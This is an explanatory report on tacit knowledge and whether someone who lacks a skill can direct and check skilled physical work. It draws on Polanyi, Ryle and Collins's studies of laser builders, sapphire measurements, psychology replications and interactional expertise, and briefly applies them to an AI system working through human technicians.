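# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to delegating skilled physical work

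## What tacit knowledge is, and what a delegator of skilled work must do

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not fully put into words, diagrams or instructions, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on without meeting, such as a table of melting points, a circuit diagram or a recipe. Most skilled physical work uses both. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Sociologists of science have since used it to explain why one laboratory often fails to repeat another's published work.

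Tacit knowledge also matters to anyone who wants skilled physical work done by someone else. In this report, the delegator is the person, organisation or machine that wants the work done, and the technician is whoever physically does it. A delegator who lacks the know-how may still be able to direct the work and judge whether the technician did it well. That depends a good deal on what sort of know-how is missing and what the delegator would need it for.

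### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example was cycling. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. She knows how to make the small movements that keep her upright, since she makes them correctly all the time, but she cannot say what they are.

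Polanyi explained this by how attention works. The cyclist attends to her riding as a whole and relies on many muscular adjustments that she is aware of only through their effect. Polanyi called the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary, and he held that nobody can have both of the same thing at once. A rider who fixed her whole attention on the elements of the skill would be unable to ride, so asking an expert to watch herself at work is a poor way to find out how she does it. An outside observer can do better. Polanyi granted that motion studies identify some of the component movements and that this may help in training, but he thought such studies always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of putting them together.

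He also answered the objection that people do teach skills. He argued that instructions always leave something out, which the pupil has to discover through her own intelligent effort because the teacher is unable to tell her. Whether an instruction is sufficient therefore depends on who receives it. One that is enough for an experienced technician may be useless to a novice, and a delegator who does not know the work is poorly equipped to judge which instructions a given worker will need.

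Polanyi extended the argument from physical skill to visual recognition. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook but has to see patients to learn what the disease looks like, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify a new insect reliably. Both recognise a pattern without being able to say adequately which features they go by. If that is right, judging a piece of work can depend on tacit knowledge as much as making it does.

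The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that no amount of the first adds up to the second. His example was a stupid chess player to whom a clever one teaches every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to apply the others would not help, because he could apply that one stupidly too, and so on without end. Similarly, a cyclist could know a cycling manual by heart and still fall off. Ryle still thought manuals were useful to learners, and he took them to be extracts from what competent people were already doing.

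Philosophers still dispute whether Ryle was right about the nature of know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but would drown if thrown into the pool. "Intellectualists", who hold that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge, commonly reply that the learner has the right fact in the wrong form, and that a skilled swimmer grasps it in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this idea obscure, or suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. The dispute probably matters less for delegation than it seems to, because neither side thinks that hearing and believing a true sentence is enough to make someone able to swim.

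### Collins's three kinds

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) gave a practical definition of tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on to one another in person but cannot, or have not, set out in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. Because it includes what scientists "have not" set out, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary knowledge that nobody happens to have recorded.

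Collins listed several reasons why knowledge goes unspoken. The expert may want to keep a trick secret, or the journal may have no room for it. Expert and learner may attend to different variables, so the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know which questions to ask; Collins calls this mismatched salience. Some things are easy to show but nearly impossible to describe. The expert does other things without realising that they matter, and a visitor may pick up the same habit without either of them noticing. People also exercise some abilities, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language, with no idea how they do it.

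*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds, based on what keeps people from stating it. Cycling involves all three.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but do not, because it is hidden, overlooked or taken for granted. A father teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle may never mention that balancing is easier at speed than at a crawl, because it has not occurred to him that she might not know. Someone could write down any given piece of this knowledge if they knew it was needed and took the trouble.

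Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balance or touch. Collins holds that scientists can in principle describe what a rider's body does, and that engineers can build a machine that does the same. People could not learn to ride by reading the description, because they acquire this sort of skill by practice, but that is a fact about how human beings learn. In a passage that the blog post *Breaking News* (2011) quotes, Collins insists that the difficulty of teaching people such actions, including the need for personal contact, "says nothing about the nature of the knowledge".

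Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can acquire only by living among the people who share it. Collins's standard example is the rules of a language. In cycling, it would include knowing how to ride in traffic, where a rider has to understand what a driver's hesitation means and who gives way to whom in a particular town. Collins thinks nobody can write this knowledge down, or at least that nobody knows how, because the right action depends on a social setting that no set of rules captures. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) reports that Collins places such knowledge in the society and describes individuals as living off it like parasites.

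This last kind is the most contested. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, the social theorist Stephen Turner argues that Collins mistakes a claim about what understanding logically requires for a factual claim about groups, and that an account of how people come to understand one another can explain the same things without a collective store of knowledge. The boundaries of the relational kind are also in question. But the practical ordering still holds fairly well: a diligent writer can put some unspoken knowledge into words, some requires practice however well it is written down, and some seems to require long membership of a community.

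Whether a skill is tacit depends partly on when it is assessed. Collins describes how esoteric procedures become routine. Laboratories learn from contact with one another what had not been obvious, scientists learn which steps matter, unspoken habits spread until most people in a field have them, and somebody packages the procedure in a device. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

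### The three jobs of a delegator

A delegator has to specify the work, answer the technician's questions as they come up, and check the result. The check may be an outcome test of whether the finished product works, or an in-process check of one step before the next begins. How much know-how the delegator needs depends on how much the technician has, because an expert, unlike a novice, can fill the gaps in a poor specification without being asked.

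Suppose a café owner asks a kitchen hand to make bread, and neither has baked before. She copies out a recipe for him with the weights, times and oven temperature. The recipe's author worked in a warm kitchen and did not think to say so. The café's kitchen is cold, so the dough has hardly risen after the stated hour. The kitchen hand puts it in the oven anyway, as instructed, and the loaf comes out hard and dense. It failed because the recipe left out a piece of relational knowledge that one more sentence would have supplied.

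Even with a faultless recipe, an owner who is not a baker can still give the kitchen hand a wrong answer. Suppose he tells her that the dough is sticky and asks whether to add flour. A baker would feel the dough, or at least ask how long he had been kneading, because more kneading often fixes sticky dough and extra flour makes a dry loaf. The owner finds nothing about stickiness in the recipe and tells him to add flour. The kitchen hand did well to ask, since a less experienced one might not have known there was anything to ask about.

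Or the recipe is sound and no question arises, but he takes the loaf out too soon. It is brown and well risen. A baker would notice that it was heavy, tap the base and hear that it was underbaked. The owner judges it by the crust and puts it on the counter. The outcome test comes late, when the first customer cuts a slice and finds the middle raw, and the owner cannot tell from that alone whether the oven, the timing or the dough was to blame.

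Competence at one of these jobs does not guarantee competence at another. The owner may have eaten good bread all her life and be able to reject a bad slice instantly, yet not know how to prevent the next one. Ryle (1949) says in *The Concept of Mind* that somebody who knows how to tie a clove-hitch exercises that knowledge in tying it, and also in instructing pupils, criticising their clumsy movements, tracing a faulty result to the error that produced it, and predicting what a lapse will lead to. These are close to the tasks of a delegator, and Ryle treats them all as uses of one body of know-how. On his view, a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew.

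Ryle then loosens the connection in two ways. A well-trained sailor boy can tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them correctly, but he probably cannot describe how to tie them, so he could check the work without being able to specify it. Judging a performance also takes less competence than giving one, since a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. In the earlier paper, Ryle went further, allowing that a man might know the principles of a practice well enough to teach it and still perform it stupidly. So a delegator needs some mastery of the work, but less than the technician's. Ryle does not say how much less, and the case of a delegator with no practical experience depends almost entirely on the answer.

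Something very like the invented café case happened among professional physicists. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, and Collins recounts that Western laboratories failed to get near that figure for some 20 years. Until the summer of 1999 their best was about 50 million. Although nobody had delegated the work to them, the Western physicists were in the position of technicians working from somebody else's account, and they met all three difficulties.

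A diagram in the Russians' book showed the crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. A group at Glasgow University had been using much longer threads, and its members had no reason to ask about the length because they did not know that a short thread would save them many wasted runs. They had also been too ready to accept a Q as the true value when several runs in a morning gave the same figure. A visiting member of the Moscow team would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed such a result. Some of what he showed them, such as how much grease to leave on the thread, cannot be described. After a second week of work with him, in June 1999, the group measured a Q above 100 million.

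This is a single case, so it is limited evidence. An Australian group also briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently. That would count as reinvention, which means solving a problem again locally because the record of the first solution is not enough to copy it. Glasgow repeated the result through personal contact, but that may not be the only way to do it.

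### A delegator with no hands

An AI system that delegates physical work has taken in more of the written record than any person could read, but it has no hands, so it must work through people who do. Ryle distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession", since a person can have a great stock of information and be unable to use it on the problem in front of him. A system that answers unfamiliar questions sensibly has more than museum-possession. Whether it can use its knowledge well enough to direct physical work is harder to say, and the answer may differ for each of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational knowledge that is missing from one manual may appear in others, where a wide reader could find it. The technician must have the somatic skill, but it is not obvious that the delegator needs it too. Whether a machine can acquire collective knowledge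 from text was disputed long before present systems existed. The AI also relies on the technician to describe whatever cameras and instruments at the bench do not pick up, and the technician cannot put everything he knows into words.

There are three competing views of how tacit knowledge limits delegation. The first, which owes much to Collins's early study of laser builders, is that skill passes only from practitioner to learner, so a delegator without access to a practitioner will fail however much it has read. The second is that someone can manage work they can't do themselves if they have what Collins calls interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do. The third is that people can write tacit knowledge down or build it into tools, so the barrier is temporary.

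They give different answers to five questions. Are designs and documents enough, as builders of nuclear weapons had reason to hope? Is it enough to hire skilled people, as several biological weapons programmes did? Can a delegator check work it cannot do? Does AI guidance make novices competent at physical tasks? What limits remain for an AI that must work through human technicians?

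## The view that skill passes only from practitioner to learner

The main evidence that skill passes only from practitioner to learner comes from physicists trying to build a new kind of laser around 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced who had learned from whom and found that nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser to work from written sources alone.

Collins had a theory of how scientists learn before he studied the laser builders. Other sociologists of the time mapped the spread of scientific knowledge with citation counts and questionnaires, as if knowledge came in units of roughly equal value. Collins thought these methods missed whatever scientists learn without noticing. He gave the example of school algebra. A teacher can show a pupil in a week how to solve an equation by moving terms across and changing their signs, but the pupil must already know how to use a symbol, which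 includes knowing that x means the same in chalk as in print and does not change with the day of the week. As with Ryle's chess maxims, more written rules would not supply this knowledge. Collins concluded that learning a science is more like learning a language than collecting items of information.

Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote the first version of the paper; a referee suggested the term (Fetz and Collins 2018, *Cracking the Crystal in STS*). He has had mixed feelings about it since, because he takes Polanyi to be concerned with personal understanding and instinct, whereas he meant the spread of a whole way of life. A delegator is at a disadvantage on Polanyi's account because experts cannot say everything they know, and on Collins's because it has not lived among them.

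### The laser builders

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser produces powerful pulses of infrared light by passing an electrical discharge through carbon dioxide gas at ordinary air pressure. The discharge runs across the beam instead of along it, and each pulse must end before the current collapses into an arc.

A Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" first operated a TEA laser early in 1968 and announced it two years later, when the work was no longer secret. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and most of it was standard in laser laboratories. Someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A laboratory that failed to build a working laser therefore probably did not lack money or equipment.

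In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he calls "Grimbledon", and five were in universities. He found them by asking at each one for the names of others. He then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through research grant applications, and searching for papers that cited the original articles. He found no others. He interviewed members of the laboratories at length, usually with a tour of the equipment, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

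With the laser, he could also tell who had acquired the skill without relying on anyone's opinion. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working laser produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

By the time of the 1974 paper, much had been written about the device, but none of the several people who had tried to build one from articles, preprints and internal reports had succeeded. The laboratories that did succeed, other than Origin, had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Collins counted twelve such transfers, and in four of them somebody had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time.

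Even after sending someone to see a working laser, laboratories often failed at their first attempt and needed more visits and calls. One British group, which entered the field too late for Collins's sample, built what seemed to be an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, and the group gave up after failing to explain why. A physicist told Collins that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because these ran perhaps one day in five.

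An apparently exact copy could have the wrong inductance, which is the tendency of a conductor to resist a sudden change in current. Too much inductance slows the pulse. In the 1974 paper, a spokesman at Origin says he looked at another laboratory's successful laser and saw that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience. In Physics Today, Collins gives a similar example involving the lead from a large capacitor to the upper electrode. People who had visited a working laboratory built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, as anyone would, and the lead was then too long for the laser to work. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart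 to place them.

The electrodes were the source of a different sort of failure. For one model of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate, which one laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory made the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

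The written record left out something essential about the lead, whereas the instructions for the electrodes specified more precision than the work needed. Those instructions came from practitioners who had built the laser themselves, and a delegator who merely passed on the equations would have repeated their mistake.

### The middle man

In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins restated the results more strongly, in a passage reproduced on the teaching page *Collins*. He wrote that no scientist built the laser from written sources alone, and that none succeeded if his informant was a "middle man" who had not built one himself. Even when the informant had built one and seemed to speak freely, the learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and sometimes did not succeed at all. Collins added that neither side could tell whether the knowledge had passed until the learner tried to build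 the laser.

The claim about middle men applies to a delegator who has never done the work, because such a delegator passes on to a technician what practitioners have written or said. The learners in Collins's study were professional physicists with well-equipped laboratories, far better able than most technicians to fill gaps in what they heard. If even they could not succeed with a well-informed middle man, hiring competent people does not make up for a delegator's lack of experience. An AI system that has read everything about a procedure but never carried it out would be in much the same position.

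It is also plausible that a middle man would fail. He can pass on the specification as well as anyone, but he is less useful when the assembled laser doesn't work, because he has no experience of lasers that failed and what was wrong with them. No middle man could have noticed the transformer, as the man from Origin did, because nobody had yet written down that transformers mattered.

But the evidence for the claim is thin. In the 1974 paper it consists of a general observation and a footnote. The observation is that every source laboratory had already built a working laser. This would be expected even if middle men were good teachers, because a physicist who wants to build a laser will ask to visit a laboratory that has one. According to the footnote, respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built the device.

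It would take quite a few more than two failures to show that the middle men were the problem, because failure was common anyway. Collins gives no figure for the failure rate, but says that attempts after visits to successful laboratories "often met with failure". Suppose half of all attempts failed even when the informant was a practitioner. If middle men were just as good, two independent attempts that relied on them would both fail a quarter of the time.

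He also does not say how long the two middle men stayed involved. A middle man who passes on the particulars and leaves is in a much weaker position than a delegator who stays in contact throughout, hears about each failure and looks for an explanation. So the finding probably applies better to a delegator who writes a set of instructions than to one who supervises the work daily. It is still a reason to doubt that a supervising delegator can succeed, since nobody in the study is known to have succeeded that way.

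### How far the evidence reaches

Collins said that his laser builders were probably unusually suitable for making his point because their field was new, and he did not claim that they were typical of scientists. Physicists learn much of their tacit knowledge as students and no longer notice it by the time they need it. The laser builders could not have learned to build this device as students, because it had been invented three years earlier. Collins offered the study as an illustration of a general argument about knowledge, which he thought would hold for other sciences unless its philosophical foundations were seriously mistaken.

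The general argument does not prove that skill passes only from practitioner to learner. The algebra example shows that written rules are useful only to somebody who already knows a good deal, but such a person can sometimes learn more without a practitioner, as people who know algebra do from books. Whether a written account is enough depends on how much knowledge the reader already shares with the writer, and the laser study is evidence about one new device, with which nobody had much experience to share.

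The effect of contact is also hard to separate from the effect of being well connected. Of the twelve transfers, six followed earlier exchanges between the same laboratories about other matters, such as electronics or other types of laser. Five more involved people who knew each other directly or through someone else. In one case, a member of the learning laboratory had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. Only one link began with a letter to a stranger. Laboratories with friends in the field may also have had more relevant experience, and Collins says that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Experience may therefore explain some of the success that he attributes to contact. The inductance examples answer this objection well, because in them visitors picked up something specific that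 readers missed.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Most of the laboratories told Collins that anyone was welcome to look around, and nobody reported an outright refusal. In practice, some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask. A member of Origin said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". If physicists were leaving things out of their articles on purpose, the failure of written sources is better evidence of rivalry among them than of the limits of writing.

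Collins gives two answers. First, knowledge failed to pass even where nobody had a reason to hide it. Grimbledon was so far ahead of the British universities that it had little to fear from them, and it helped everyone who asked until the enquiries became a burden. The Canadians, who were even further ahead, published details and received visitors from all over the world, yet learners still failed because the Canadians themselves did not know what mattered. Second, Collins argues in the later paper on the sapphire measurements that a laboratory visit also overcomes concealment.

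The first answer is persuasive for the cases it covers, but it is hard to know how many there were. Collins writes that information flowed freely "as far as could be seen", but he also reports that it took detailed technical probing to get anyone to admit to holding things back. The second answer changes the subject somewhat, because the owner of a trade secret could write it down. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) takes up secrets for this reason, and argues that they show how ambiguous the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge is. The distinction matters to a delegator because a secret is an obstacle only until somebody publishes or leaks the missing detail, while no document will contain knowledge that nobody can state.

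The short lead belongs to neither category. People who copied a working laser copied its short lead without knowing that it mattered, and the people they copied from had apparently done the same. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this was not knowledge of any kind, because nobody was paying attention to the length of the lead. The lead was short because the one before it had been short. Pinch (2013) has also questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

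Collins would count the short lead as unrecognised knowledge, his term for habits that a visitor picks up without either side noticing. That label may be generous, but changing it would not help a delegator much, because a technician whose lead is too long would still have a laser that does not work. The problem can be temporary, however, because Collins accepts that once scientists learn what matters, they can pass it on without meeting. He did this himself in Physics Today, where he explained the problem with the lead in a few sentences that any reader could follow.

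Much of what the study found may therefore be specific to young technologies. The inventors did not understand their own laser. One of them told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a scientist who already had a working laser and explicit instructions had surprising difficulty building a second. This is awkward for the view that skill passes from practitioners to learners, because he was both. He lacked an understanding of why the first laser worked, and nobody else had it either.

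Better documents eventually appeared. A footnote in *The TEA Set* describes a recent article in an instruments journal that gave scale drawings, electrode coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university laboratory had set out to build a laser from it. Its members first telephoned the article's authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct, and as a result decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to have an outside contractor machine them. Collins remarked that the outcome should be interesting. In 1985 he still maintained that no scientist had succeeded in building one from written sources alone.

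The telephone call can support either side. It shows that readers of an unusually complete article still wanted to talk to someone who had done the work. But the authors answered the question about tolerances in words, so they could have printed the answer, and they presumably knew it was worth printing once somebody had asked. The study shows that learners needed answers from practitioners and sometimes also needed to watch them. It does not show that learners always have to watch a practitioner, because Collins counts telephone calls as personal contact in the 1974 paper.

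In 2021 he recalled that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser, but that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory that had one. In 1974, however, he had written that the early articles did little more than claim priority, and that some of the scientists thought them more misleading than helpful. The 1974 account is probably more reliable because it was written much closer to the events. It also supports the view less, because the failure of poor articles is weak evidence of what good ones could do.

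Some laboratories could buy a TEA laser instead of building one. Origin and another North American laboratory sold patent rights to two Canadian firms, which began to manufacture it. By the time of the paper, one British laboratory had bought a finished laser after failing to build its own. Three of the seven laboratories in the study mainly wanted the beam for other experiments, so buying a laser would have served them just as well. But the manufacturers had needed continuing consultancy from the inventors as well as engineers' drawings, so someone still had to learn from a practitioner before anyone could buy the laser.

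Skill cannot pass only from practitioner to learner, since the first practitioner had nobody to learn from. Origin built its laser by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. Collins accepts that another laboratory might build one the same way without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version of the laser. The defensible form of the view is that people can copy a new and poorly understood device only through contact with someone who has made it work, and must otherwise reinvent it, which is slow and may fail.

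Contact also takes up practitioners' time. One of the laser's inventors calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles to speak about it in the year after its announcement, and he said the demand halted his development programme for that whole year. If a skill passes only from person to person, the number of people who can learn it at any one time depends on how many practitioners there are and how much time they will give. Rivalry reduces that number further. When Collins told the British universities about one another, none of them got in touch. He later told one laboratory about useful progress at another, but the first made no attempt to follow this up.

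### Replication in psychology

The laser study is more than fifty years old, and scientists publish far more detail about their methods than they did then. Psychologists in particular have made an effort to do so since the early 2010s, when failures to reproduce several well-known results led to talk of a "replication crisis". If Collins's findings were mainly due to secretive laboratories and articles that lacked detail, the problem should have shrunk considerably.

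In *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that tried to repeat influential studies, nearly all in psychology or neighbouring fields. They interviewed the leader of every project and about 20 other researchers, and watched the work in six projects. Most of the researchers began with what Collins calls an algorithmic model of replication, in which a competent person who follows the original instructions gets a valid repetition. One expected the work to be clearer than ordinary research because so much was already there.

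The researchers found the original papers vague, and one said of the instructions, "Every time I read it, I read something different." Many had to consult the original authors. One thought that the paper she was replicating was well reported, but said that her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the people who wrote it, even though the work was data processing and involved no physical skill. She explained that it is very hard to write down every detail.

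The researchers published their materials, data and decision rules online to make things easier for whoever came next. This does not seem to have solved the problem. New protocols still needed clarification, even though their authors were fully aware of the problem when they wrote them. One researcher asked her students to repeat her own earlier studies and found that they usually could not.

The experimenters also had to learn skills. In one project, an assistant had to be strict and cold enough to stress the participants. She learned by practising and by copying her supervisor, who liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants first so they would know how it felt. In another, an assistant learning to use an eye tracker was told she would have to "get a feeling for it" and should perhaps practise on a roommate. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues found that such skill was obviously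 important in every project where they observed laboratory work. They chose their material partly for its relevance to Collins's ideas, so it is not surprising that they found examples. Still, the examples come from a different science and a different half-century, and the people involved had good reason to write everything down.

The effects of lacking skill are harder to identify in psychology, because there is no obvious physical sign of failure, such as a smoking wall. If a replication fails to find the original effect, either the experimenters did something wrong or the effect was never there. The researchers tried to deal with this by agreeing in advance on what would count as success. In one project, 98% of the original participants had behaved as predicted, and the team argued over whether to require 75% or 50% this time. The proponent of 50% gave way, largely because reviewers might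 prefer the stricter figure. Most of the argument came before the results were in, whereas Collins had found that scientists argued about such things afterward. Even so, members of one team agreed on their data but still argued at length about whether to report that the original result had been replicated.

There is some statistical evidence that skill matters here too. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* draws on a large project that repeated many published psychology experiments. Beforehand, the project's members rated how much expertise each study would take to replicate. Studies rated as needing moderate expertise or more mostly produced effects close to zero when repeated, although a few produced sizeable ones. Studies rated as needing little or no expertise showed a different pattern. The analysis is preliminary, and the difference could have arisen because the replicators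 lacked skill or because the more demanding original studies tended to be wrong.

The psychologists' experience also gives a less discouraging picture of middle men. One man in the study managed a laboratory that took part in several large replications, in each of which many laboratories followed the same protocol. He described himself as a go-between for the people who wrote the protocol and his own research assistants. He went through the instructions, explained them to the assistants, and asked the protocol's writers, by message or video call, about anything he could not explain. His role was close to a delegator's, and he began each new experiment without having designed or run it.

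He had advantages that Collins's middle men may not have had. He had managed similar work before, so he probably knew where instructions tend to be unclear, and he was present while the assistants worked. Most importantly, whenever a question came up, he asked the people who had written the protocol. A delegator that has only the documents has to answer such questions itself.

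## The view that a director can manage work without being able to do it

Collins is also the main source of a more hopeful view of delegation than his laser study suggests. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are extremely faint ripples in space. By the end of the decade he was taking part in their technical arguments, although he had never built a detector. He called this ability interactional expertise, to distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

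Collins and his colleague Robert Evans introduced the term "interactional expertise" in print in 2002 and made it part of a general account of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they explain that conversation cannot teach anyone to do a job, but that long immersion in practitioners' talk can teach an outsider enough to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. In *Virtual diversity* (2024), Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo apply this to technical managers, who they say can make sound judgements about procedures they could not carry out themselves.

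The best argument that a director can manage work without being able to do it comes from ordinary teamwork. On a large project, each specialist has to fit his work to that of colleagues whose jobs he cannot do. If nobody could understand a job without being able to do it, the specialists could not coordinate.

### An argument about noise

Collins and Evans illustrate interactional expertise with an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational wave detectors with arms 4 kilometres long. Collins claimed that Barish did not yet know enough about noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal, to build such expensive machines with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the required level, and that the full-sized detectors would gain the rest of the sensitivity from being a hundred times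 as long.

Collins then asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", a configuration the large detectors would need to have enough light. It had not. He asked whether the new configuration might introduce noise that the prototype had never shown. "Of course," said Barish, but he thought this called for hard engineering work and saw no reason to do more fundamental research first.

A good director asks questions like the ones Collins asked. Collins found an assumption in an expert's argument that might not hold, and he found it in conversation, without time to look anything up. He also warned readers who had followed his explanation of the physics that they might feel they understood as much as he did, and invited them to guess his next question before reading on.

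However, the exchange has two weaknesses as evidence about management. A practitioner had pointed Collins towards the problem, since he was drawing on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. Collins also did not have to decide anything. Barish would act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas Collins wrote that "nothing turns on what I think". Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational wave data analysis himself and got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans describe that attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

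### The imitation game

Collins and Evans also made a stronger claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. They proposed that someone with only interactional expertise can in principle become so fluent that no test of language alone would distinguish her from a practitioner. They present this as a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and in 2004 they began testing it with the imitation game, the parlour game from which Alan Turing developed his test for machines.

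In the basic version, a judge who belongs to some group questions two people she cannot see. One is a member and answers naturally, while the other pretends to be a member. The judge compares their answers and says which is the pretender. If pretenders are as fluent as members, judges will be right only about half the time. Collins chose a test of conversation because, he says, people often make technical decisions by debating in committees (quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, 2008).

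*Experiments with interactional expertise*, which Collins and Evans published with two colleagues in 2006, compares colour-blind people with people who lack perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people with normal colour vision, who talk about colour constantly. Perfect pitch is rare, so most people without it have hardly ever talked to anyone who has it. If fluency depends on having an ability, both groups should fail when they pretend to have the one they lack, but if it depends on immersion in talk, only the colour-blind should pass.

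Colour-blind people passed as people who see colour, but people without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who have it. Neither group had the ability it claimed, so the difference is fairly good evidence that immersion matters. The failures also show that the judges could catch a pretender. It is less certain that the colour-blind were indistinguishable from people who see colour, since a crude test can miss a real difference. Collins had run imitation games in the late 1980s with men pretending to be women, without success. He and Evans now call those early games noisy and inefficient, and report that in a better version, judges of both sexes identify the pretenders more often than chance.

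Collins then tried to pass as a physicist himself. *Faking versus making* describes a test in which physicists emailed half a dozen questions about gravitational waves to Collins and to a real physicist, who both had to answer without looking anything up. Other physicists read the two sets of answers and tried to pick out the sociologist. Collins passed, and he passed a second test some years later.

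Collins had been immersed in the field for nearly a decade by the first test, and the conditions helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions, nobody asked about his PhD supervisor, and an editor removed obvious signs of style so that the judges would concentrate on the substance. Collins and Evans report these conditions and say that a real imitation game may be too demanding for most fieldworkers. They recommend that other researchers at least imagine taking one and ask where they would fail.

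Even a perfect score would leave much of a delegator's work untested. The questions were general, and Collins could answer them from what he had heard physicists say. A technician's question is usually about the particular thing in front of him, and he may describe it badly or leave out the detail that matters. The café owner might have learned to talk about bread well enough to fool a panel of bakers and still given the wrong advice about the sticky dough.

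### Directors who had practised something else

Directors of large scientific projects make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed research, and the scientists who do the research must accept and respect those decisions. In a paper summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*, Collins and Gary Sanders (2007) use interviews with two such directors to argue that directors manage this through interactional expertise together with referred expertise, which is experience of one field applied to another.

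A director who once built particle detectors may not know how to polish a telescope mirror. But she has probably seen a component work on the bench and fail when installed, and she knows roughly what an engineer means by "nearly finished". Some of this knowledge can be put into words. Pinch, Collins and a colleague (1996) describe a veterinary surgeon who could not find the ferret's uterus he was trying to remove. He searched six times and then decided to close the wound. He could not have taught a novice to operate by talking, but he could have told him to repeat a failed search about half a dozen times before giving up. Pinch and his colleagues call such advice a second-order measure of skill. A director needs many of these measures because she often has to decide whether to let a technician keep trying.

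Two interviews are not much evidence, particularly when the interviewees are explaining how they do their own jobs. The directors also had research experience in other fields, so their success would show that practice in one science can help someone run another, not that a director needs no practical experience at all. Collins and Evans say it is unclear whether such managers count as interactional experts or as contributory experts who use referred expertise, and that the distinction does not seem to matter much. It does matter a great deal for a delegator that has never practised anything, because such a delegator has no expertise from another field to draw on.

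Rodrigo Ribeiro, a sociologist who worked with Collins, studied three Japanese-Portuguese interpreters who come closer to that position. They had spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company transfer technology to a Brazilian one. Ribeiro argues that the job required interactional expertise in steel-making, since an interpreter has to understand what an engineer means before translating it. The interpreters were middle men like those who failed Collins's laser builders, but they stayed for decades and had practitioners on both sides to correct them.

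Ribeiro found, however, that the interpreters' work also brought them into a great deal of physical contact with steel-making, and he thought this undoubtedly made the language easier to learn. An interpreter who has stood near a furnace knows what the engineers are pointing at. The interpreters were also conveying other people's decisions, not deciding for themselves what steelworkers should do. In a second paper, Ribeiro describes them as buffers who kept relations cordial by preventing the two sides from confronting each other's customs and beliefs directly.

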